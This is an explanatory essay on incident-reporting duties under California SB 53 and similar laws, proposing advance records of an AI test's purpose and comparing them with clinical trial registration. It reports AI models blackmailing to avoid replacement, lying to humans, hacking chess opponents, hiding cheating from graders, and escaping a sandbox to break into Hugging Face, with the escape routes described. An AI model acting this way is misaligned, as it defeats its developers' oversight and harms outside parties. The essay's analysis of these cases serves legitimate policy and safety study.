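# Recording the purpose of an AI safety test in advance, and what that settles about incidents

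## Why does it matter whether a test was designed to produce a behaviour?

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The companies that build large AI models run evaluations during development and again before release, and government institutes and independent laboratories run their own. Some evaluations measure skill, for example by counting how many programming tasks a model finishes. Others test conduct by putting the model in a situation where lying, cheating or evading its supervisors would give it an advantage, and recording what it does.

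A transcript from a test of a model's behaviour can look alarming to anyone who does not know how it was produced, and this has begun to matter in law. Since January 2026, California has required developers to tell the state about some kinds of dangerous model behaviour, including deception of the developer, but they do not have to report deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. New York and Illinois have adopted the same wording. The purpose of a test can therefore determine whether a developer must report an event, and the developer is often the only party that knows the purpose. One proposed safeguard is for developers to record the purpose in writing before they run the test.

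### Why testers provoke bad behaviour

Serious misconduct may require a motive and an opportunity that seldom occur together in ordinary use, and when they do, the model may be working inside a customer's computer network. Testers therefore supply both in a closed environment instead of waiting for misconduct to occur.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing that September, describes several results of such testing. In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an extramarital affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer to stay in place. Because the researchers had given the model both a motive and a means for blackmail, the result is informative about what it will do under that kind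 of pressure, but much less informative about how often it would do the same in ordinary office work.

The committee also recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4, during testing, tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. In another study, models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program and make it forfeit. The committee does not explain whether the testers in these two cases set out to provoke the behaviour or came across it by chance, an important omission for a legislator deciding how worried to be.

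The same analysis describes an older case of behaviour that a video game clearly wasn't built to produce. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing game. The system found that it could score more points by circling in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, than by winning the race.

Behaviour is elicited if a test was designed to produce it, as in the blackmail experiment, and spontaneous otherwise, as with the boat. Spontaneous behaviour can occur during a test of something else as well as in ordinary use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

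Two findings about an event need separate names because people confuse them. Elicitation status is whether a given behaviour was elicited or spontaneous. Incident status is whether an event counts as a reportable incident under a given rule. A model's spontaneous lie about a spelling mistake is not a reportable incident under any of the laws discussed here, but an evaluation that worked exactly as its designers intended could produce one under the California law if somebody died.

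### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

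1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), or alters them or takes them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
3. A frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions, one of which concerns evaluations.

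"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

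Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. Only the deception kind can be reported before anyone is hurt, and it is also the only kind with an exemption for evaluations. The Assembly committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an earlier version of the bill in which unauthorised access to a model's weights counted as an incident even without injury, and loss of control counted if it damaged property. By September the legislature had narrowed both. The exemption was already in the July wording and did not change, but it mattered more after the narrowing because it applied to the only kind of incident that could still be reported to the state before anyone was hurt.

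The exemption is still reasonable. Without it, a developer might have to report tests that succeeded in getting a model to deceive, and the state would receive many reports of models doing what testers had coaxed them to do. Developers would also have a reason to run fewer such tests. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that if a reporting duty arises only when a company assesses a risk, and nothing sets a minimum for the assessment, the company gains by assessing less.

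### The fourth kind, element by element

Under SB 53, the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". GPT-4's story about its eyesight would not qualify, because it told the story to a hired stranger. The law does not define "deceptive techniques". Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut without trying to hide it may only have been using every available means to finish its task.

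The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. In ordinary usage, controls limit what a model can do, for example by blocking its internet connection, and monitoring lets staff see what it has done. A model that exaggerates its progress in a status report deceives its developer, possibly without affecting either. If a model openly switches off its own activity log, it interferes with monitoring but deceives nobody. The wording leaves unclear whether an attempt is enough or the subversion has to succeed.

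The statute exempts some behaviour in tests by requiring that it occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The words "this behavior" refer to the deception just described, so an event is not exempt merely because a test was running. Arnold and Llerena take this view of the OpenAI case, where they consider the condition arguably met, even though the events began inside a test, because the evaluation was designed to test hacking skill on a set task. It is less clear how closely the test has to match the behaviour. Suppose testers want to see whether a model will lie about having finished its work, and the model forges a supervisor's approval to gain access to a locked system. Both acts are deception, but the statute gives no standard for deciding whether they are the same behaviour.

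Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition the July version of the bill lacked. Arnold and Llerena expect it to be the hardest to satisfy, at least in the OpenAI case, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions to some degree. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event shows increased risk without more information, which incident reports are meant to gather.

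All of these elements have to hold at once, so elicited deception can't be an incident of the fourth kind, however dangerous the model has turned out to be. Spontaneous deception may or may not be an incident, because the developer still has to consider the degree of risk.

### Deadlines, reports and the other two states

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The reporting form must cover four items:

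- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition as California, though the deadlines differ. Both texts (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeat California's description of the fourth kind word for word, including the exemption, and keep the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*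 (2026) that New York's governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident |
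| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for most provisions; January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

### Who decides what the test was for

SB 53 does not require a developer to write down, before running an evaluation, what the evaluation is designed to elicit. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, but they could do all of this without stating the purpose of a particular test in advance.

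The developer therefore makes the first judgement about elicitation status after the event, when it already knows what the model did and what follows from each answer. If it decides that the behaviour was spontaneous, it may have to file a report, answer questions from officials and perhaps delay a release. If it decides that the behaviour was elicited, it owes no report under the fourth kind. The 15-day clock doesn't start either, because it runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident and, on the developer's view, there has not been one. New York and Illinois tie the clock to facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which gives the developer less room to reach the conclusion that suits it. But the purpose of the test is one of those facts, and the developer holds the evidence for it.

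A test's stated purpose can change after an incident without anyone lying. A team might give a model a long programming job to see how well it writes code, with software recording every command. Midway through, the model disables the recording and inserts false entries to cover the gap. That day, everyone calls the exercise a coding test. A week later, an engineer remarks that the team had always been curious about tampering and had included the recorder partly for that reason. This may be true of one or two people on the team. By the time the lawyers ask, the team is describing the exercise as a test of tampering as well, and the event is exempt.

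If a developer wrongly treats an event as exempt, the reporting form cannot correct the mistake. The form has a question about why an event qualifies as an incident, but there is no matching form for explaining why an event does not qualify. The event may therefore leave no trace outside the company.

SB 53 provides some checks. It protects employees responsible for critical-safety risks who tell the attorney general about violations of the law. An engineer who remembers the coding test differently could use that protection, but would have only one recollection to set against several others. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, but must first learn that something happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, warns that without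 robust third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, which would not include the quiet misclassification of a test.

Failing to record a test's purpose in advance can also hurt an honest developer. A company that designed a test to produce deception, and got it, has no document from before the event to show a sceptical official, so its explanation sounds the same as a dishonest company's excuse.

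### Two readings of "designed"

Even knowing exactly how a test came about would not settle every case, because "designed" has two ordinary meanings and none of the three statutes specifies which one applies. A test "designed to elicit deception" could be one that the testers meant to elicit deception, or one whose setup would predictably elicit it, whatever the testers intended.

The two readings usually agree. Anyone shown the setup of the blackmail experiment could have guessed what it was for. They disagree when a test is badly built. Suppose testers want to measure programming skill but misconfigure the environment, so that the model cannot finish the task with the permissions it has, and a monitor blocks the only workaround. An experienced colleague would predict an attempt to fool the monitor. If the model makes one, its behaviour is spontaneous on the first reading and elicited on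 the second. The reverse can also happen. Testers hoping to provoke deception may write a scenario that gives the model no reason to deceive, and the model may then deceive them for some other reason.

The first reading fits the statutory phrase better, since "designed to elicit" describes a purpose. Arnold and Llerena appear to read it this way, because they ask what the OpenAI evaluation was for and whether its designers had contemplated what happened. But outsiders can't easily verify the testers' purpose, especially when the testers work for the developer. They can examine the test setup and, with enough access, rerun it. However, a rule based only on the setup would reward carelessness, because a developer that left more opportunities for misbehaviour in its test environments could call more behaviour elicited. It would also invite hindsight bias, since surprising events tend to look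 predictable after they happen. On balance, the phrase seems better read as referring to the testers' purpose, with the setup as evidence of that purpose. A document that recorded both in advance would be useful on either reading.

Under the proposal, the developer writes an advance record, fixed before a test runs, that states the test's purpose, setup, target behaviour and limits. The target behaviour is what the test is meant to bring out, and the record describes its kind, its severity and the setting in which it may occur. If the model then deceives its developer during the test, staff compare what happened with the record. Deception that fits the description counts as elicited. Deception of another kind, of greater severity or outside the permitted setting counts as spontaneous, and the developer must then ask whether the event meets the rest of the definition of a critical safety incident.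 The developer still makes the first judgement, but uses a record it wrote before it knew the result.

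## Could an advance record have settled the status of the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

An advance record would probably have settled whether OpenAI's test was designed to elicit behavior like the Hugging Face intrusion, but not whether the intrusion was a reportable incident under California's law. Journalists, lawyers and a state official gave different accounts of how the law applied to it. They differed partly over the test's purpose, which a record would have stated. But they also had to consider deception and catastrophic risk, which depend on what the agents did and how one reads the statute.

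### From a hacking test to a break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident, published that August, that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to know the most the models could do. To contain the models, OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. They could still fetch software packages through an internal service, and they used that service to get out of the sandbox.

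Agents had been misusing the service since May. During training, some of them needed files they could not reach and began leaving notes in the service for other agents to find. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a forged credential to become administrators of the service.

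The next day, June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice.

Heavy agent traffic brought the service down on July 4. The next day, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control, so they shut the service off and blocked the known flaws. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. According to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, although the June 27 responders had identified it.

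Agents had regained internet access by July 8, and the following night one of them found a new way around the network controls through the same service. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its systems, using credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it with the ExploitGym runs on July 20 and announced this a day later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

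### Three accounts of how the law applied

*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article published by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED the week of OpenAI's announcement, took the firmest position. It reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It also described reportable incidents as only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out incidents involving deception, the only kind with an exemption for evaluations. The article also said that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or break into another company, which counts against the article's own reading.

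Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, also doubted that OpenAI had to report, but for nearly the opposite reason. They thought the exemption arguably did not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They saw the catastrophic-risk requirement as the bigger obstacle to a reporting duty. The intrusion had caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which they considered far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

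The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. When Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later asked about the law, a spokesperson for the office replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office did not say in either remark which element was missing.

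"Threshold" sounds more like a level of harm or risk than an exemption for tests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, used the word in a similar way when she said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If Snow meant a level of harm or risk, the office agreed with Arnold and Llerena about the main obstacle, and the purpose of the test didn't affect its answer. But the office may equally have relied on the exemption, as KQED did. Developers preparing for the next such event would want to know which, because a more harmful escape from a hacking test would be reportable under the first explanation but might not be under the second.

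### What the record would have said about the exemption

Suppose that OpenAI had fixed an advance record before the first ExploitGym run in June. Going by what the company has since said about its intentions, the record might have contained these entries:

- **Purpose:** to measure whether the model can find and exploit a security flaw by itself, without getting the answer some other way.
- **Target behaviour:** attacks on the machines assigned to each task.
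- **Limits:** no access to the internet, and use of the package service only to install software.
- **Setup:** filters against dangerous hacking switched off.

This record includes neither deceiving OpenAI nor attacking anyone outside the sandbox, so staff comparing the events with it would have classified the break-in, and any accompanying deception, as spontaneous. KQED's reading would then have been very hard to defend.

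The list of permitted targets would have done the most to settle the intrusion's status. If the record had described the behaviour being tested only as "finding and exploiting security flaws", that description would have fit the attack on Hugging Face quite accurately. A company could then have argued that the agents did what the test was meant to bring out, only in the wrong place.

In this case, an advance record would mostly have confirmed what OpenAI said without one. The company calls the agents' actions unintended and has not claimed that it designed ExploitGym to produce deception. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public when OpenAI gave its account, and the benchmark's purpose was also publicly known.

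A record would have been more useful in another case that KQED mentions. An early version of Mythos, a model from Anthropic, escaped from a closed system and messaged the researcher who had challenged it to escape. It then worked out a route to the open internet. The escape was elicited, since the researcher asked for it. Whether the rest was elicited depends on how far the researcher meant the model to go, and an outsider can't find that out afterwards unless somebody wrote it down.

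The record would not have settled which of the two readings of "designed" to use. The intrusion was clearly spontaneous if the word refers to the testers' purpose. That conclusion is harder to defend if it refers to the setup, because there were good reasons to expect some kind of cheating. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. Arnold and Llerena recount that, a few months earlier, the evaluation organisation METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

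An experienced tester who knew all this might well have predicted that agents would look for the answers, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would break into another company to get them. OpenAI blames the intrusion on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". A record of the setup would have let outsiders judge how predictable the behaviour was, but only a court or the legislature can decide whether predictability matters.

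### What it would have left open

Without the exemption, the event still had to be an incident of one of the four kinds. Three of them require actual harm of a type that did not occur, and no advance record could have changed that. The fourth kind, deception, has further elements that are harder to judge.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The technical report has since given some evidence that they had. Agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide the cheating from the automated graders, and they stated this aim explicitly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

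This is deception in the ordinary sense, but it's not obvious that it counts under the statute. The agents aimed it at grading software, and a lawyer for the company could argue that misleading a grader is not the same as misleading the developer. One could reply that a developer running thousands of tests sees most of them only through such software. Tricking a grader also may not subvert "controls or monitoring" at all, because a grader measures success at a task.

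The forged credential of June 26 fits the statute's wording better. The agents used it to get control of the package service, which belonged to OpenAI and was part of the boundary around the sandbox, so one act was arguably both the deceptive technique and the subversion of a control. However, security engineers would call it an ordinary exploit. Many exploits work by feeding false information to a machine, and if all of them are "deceptive techniques", the word "deceptive" adds very little to the statute.

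An advance record could have helped a little with these questions. A list of the test's limits would have shown which controls were in force and that the agents had broken them. A statement that the model had to find each flaw itself would have made it harder to excuse a stolen answer as a clever shortcut. The record could not have settled whether fooling a program amounts to deceiving the company that runs it.

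The element of catastrophic risk would have been the hardest to settle. There is considerable evidence that the event showed increased risk. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and says that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. The statute also lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe.

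However, when OpenAI later reran the benchmark with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is some reassurance about customers' use, but it is little evidence about the risk from research models, which OpenAI was running without those protections when the intrusion happened.

The statute also does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and an advance record might have helped to provide one. If OpenAI had written down beforehand how capable it expected the research model to be, and how severe its worst behaviour was likely to be, a result far beyond those expectations would have been evidence of an increase. Someone would still have had to judge whether the increase was material and whether it concerned catastrophes on the scale the statute covers.

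### What might have changed on June 27

An advance record could have helped before any argument about reporting arose. Agents may legitimately scan a network and take over a server in a hacking test, so a responder who sees this activity has to work out whether it belongs to the test. Whatever the on-call staff were thinking on June 27, a list of permitted targets would have given them something definite to check. The list would not have included the package service, which OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack. If the record had also required staff to stop a run whose agents crossed a limit, the advice would very likely have been different.

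Even with an advance record, the intrusion might still have happened. OpenAI took a stronger measure than stopping one run when it shut off the whole package service on July 5, and agents still found another way out within days of the restart. To prevent the break-in, somebody would have had to conclude that the environment was unsafe for any further hacking tests. A record for a single run would have shown that its agents had exceeded their limits, but not that the next run's agents would do so by a different route.

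The state would not have learned of the danger in time either. Even if the events of June 27 had met every element of the definition and OpenAI had recognised this that day, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws would have fallen on June 30, more than a week before the escape, but neither law's reporting duty was yet in force.

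### The state's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models that it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI denies having been careless. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's statement to the Associated Press that the suit singles OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

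The state can succeed on either of its two claims without proving that a critical safety incident, as SB 53 defines it, occurred. Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state is asking for orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

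SB 53 is concerned with a model that deceives its own developer. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, says the alleged fraudulent acts include the agents' use of impersonation and of stolen or falsified credentials to get into other organisations' systems. Under the complaint's theory, deceiving outsiders counts, whether or not OpenAI had designed a test to elicit it.

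The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the models and the environment, which supports a claim that OpenAI was at fault. But the same argument could help OpenAI if a court applied SB 53 and read "designed to elicit" as referring to the setup of a test, because behaviour that the setup would predictably produce would count as elicited and be exempt. It would be odd for a company to escape a reporting duty by showing that the incident was foreseeable, which is another reason to prefer the reading based on purpose.

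Although the lawsuit does not depend on elicitation status, advance records could still be important evidence in a case like it. A record would help the state if it banned contact with outside networks and the company continued the test after agents had made such contact, but it would help the company if it set careful limits and the company promptly halted the test. Advance records would be most valuable for incidents that outsiders know little about. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the state alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The others may not have a victim with its own logs, as Hugging Face had, and an investigator would then have to rely much more on what the developer wrote before each test.

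## What has registering clinical trials in advance achieved, and where has it failed?

Medical researchers have been filing their plans in advance for more than twenty years, and their experience can inform proposals for AI developers to keep similar records. Registration let people find out which trials had taken place and what they were supposed to measure. It did much less to make researchers report the outcomes they had planned to report. Outsiders could often compare the plan with the published article, but few did, and journals and regulators seldom used what power they had to act on the differences.

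### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by giving it to some of them and a placebo or an older treatment to the rest. The researchers choose a primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within five years. They also choose secondary outcomes, which might include blood pressure or days spent in hospital.

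Before registries existed, readers of medical journals usually couldn't tell what the researchers had planned to measure, or how many other trials of the same drug had gone unpublished. If ten teams test a useless drug and only the team with a lucky result publishes, doctors see one success and no failures.

A single trial can also produce a misleading result by chance. Suppose researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes for a drag-free comparison of a drug that does nothing, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the researchers then present that outcome as the main one, this is outcome switching, which means reporting different outcomes from those named in the study's plan, without saying so. They may do it in good faith, much as a team that ran a coding test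 may come to believe that it was always curious about tampering.

Outcome switching was common before registration. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* describes a check on trials that two Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of them, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome by the time they published. Statistically significant outcomes were also more likely than others to be published.

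### How registration works

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 law. Researchers enter the study's purpose, design, locations, rules for who can take part, and primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*). This is a form of preregistration, which means depositing a study's plan, with a date outsiders can check, before the results are known.

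Researchers can change a registry entry after the trial has begun, sometimes for good reason. The registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so readers can see the plan as it stood when the trial started. They may need to check it, because researchers don't always mention the change when they publish. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* covers 87 registry entries for COVID-19 trials. Researchers had changed the primary outcome in 19 of them and justified the change in the publication for eight of those 19.

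Many researchers did not register their trials until journal editors gave them a reason to. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, from 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, required researchers who wanted to publish in a member journal to register a trial before enrolling the first participant. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that its entries rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year. The editors controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, and they didn't have to search for unregistered trials because researchers submitted manuscripts to them.

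Congress made registration a legal duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The act covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest safety trials. The sponsor, the organisation or person in charge of a trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, which is slightly later than the editors require. The sponsor must also post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that sponsors must post both favourable and unfavourable results, whether or not the product reaches the market.

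### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking sign that registration changed anything comes from heart research. Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

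Kaplan and Irvin also noted that researchers in 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had still been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, the share of successful trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

However, this before-and-after comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. The set does not include both registered and unregistered trials from the same years, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also began to demand fuller reports.

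Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations more easily. The share of trials using placebos was about the same in both periods, so the later trials had not shifted towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would have made benefits harder to find. They also doubt that a shortage of promising new drugs was responsible, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier researchers had already studied. They conclude that the association deserves more investigation and that their study design cannot establish cause.

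Another reason for doubt is that they counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which is a much weaker test than registration before the first patient enrols. Twelve of the 25 later trials had funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so many of the twelve were probably under way before there was anywhere to register. Registering midway can still commit researchers to an outcome, provided they haven't yet seen the results. But if registration caused the drop, it was a weaker form of registration than the journal editors later required.

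### A third of trials still change their main outcome

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. The trials' researchers had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them. In 46 of those 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in 23 of the 46, and it did in 19.

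Ten years later, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) reported a similar check on 559 published trials.

| | Mathieu and colleagues, 2009 | *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | 89 (28%) | 4 (1%) |
| Registered only after the trial ended | 48 (15%) | 92 (16%) |
| Primary outcome missing or unclear | 39 (12%) | 74 (13%) |
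| Registered in time with a clear primary outcome | 147 (46%) | 389 (70%) |
| Of those, published with a changed primary outcome | 46 (31%) | 130 (33%) |

The samples come from different sets of journals, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, it shows that almost everyone had started registering and usable plans had become much more common. But late and unclear entries were about as common as before, and researchers with a usable plan were no more likely to stick to it.

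Later reviews have supported the figure of about a third. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 earlier studies and found a median of 31%. The largest recent synthesis, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), covers research published up to the end of 2019. It found primary outcome discrepancies in 29% to 37% of studies and secondary outcome discrepancies in 50% to 75%. The rate varies by field. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 literature review, cites a study of cancer trials that found outcome switching in only 18%.

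These figures are about half the 62% from Denmark, but some of the apparent improvement may arise because checking articles against registry entries is less demanding. The Danish check used the full plans that researchers had submitted for ethical approval, which contain more detail for an article to contradict.

### What journals did with complaints

Most of these studies appeared years after the trials they examined, but a team based at Oxford tried to correct the record while the articles were still new. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline on reporting trials that allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has started if they disclose and explain the change.

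For each trial, the team looked for a full plan dated before the trial began. If they could not find one, they used the registry's archive to recover the last entry from before the start date. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any new ones. They accepted differences in wording and counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's researchers had disclosed it. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

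Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The articles reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of more than five new outcomes each without identifying them as new.

These numbers measure how often researchers broke the guideline, not how often they misled doctors. The team deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy mattered to patients, and a missing secondary outcome may matter very little. Missing primary outcomes are more worrying, and the team found that 13 of the 67 trials had at least one.

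Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* received seven between them and published them all, at least online.

The journals' editors gave different explanations. *The New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but doing so takes several hours per article. *JAMA* regarded inaccurate registry entries as mainly a problem for the people who oversee registries. *Annals* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", although Goldacre and colleagues were asking researchers to disclose changes, not to avoid them.

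*Annals* had a stronger case when it complained that registry entries can be vague or out of date. For one of its trials, the team found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in the trial's own plan. An AI developer could create the same problem by keeping different descriptions of a test with its safety staff and its engineers, then choosing between them after an incident.

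Even a precise plan can be misread. *The New England Journal* insisted that a trial of a hepatitis C drug had reported a planned outcome because a table gave patients' virus levels at week four. The plan and the table both referred to "week four", but the plan meant four weeks after treatment ended and the table meant the fourth week of treatment.

### Overdue results and missing fines

Registration also lets outsiders count the trials whose results never appeared, because each entry shows when the results are due. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials that could be identified as due to report under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and had posted none for 1,523. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018. Companies did better than universities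 and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government did worst, with 31% of its trials reported on time.

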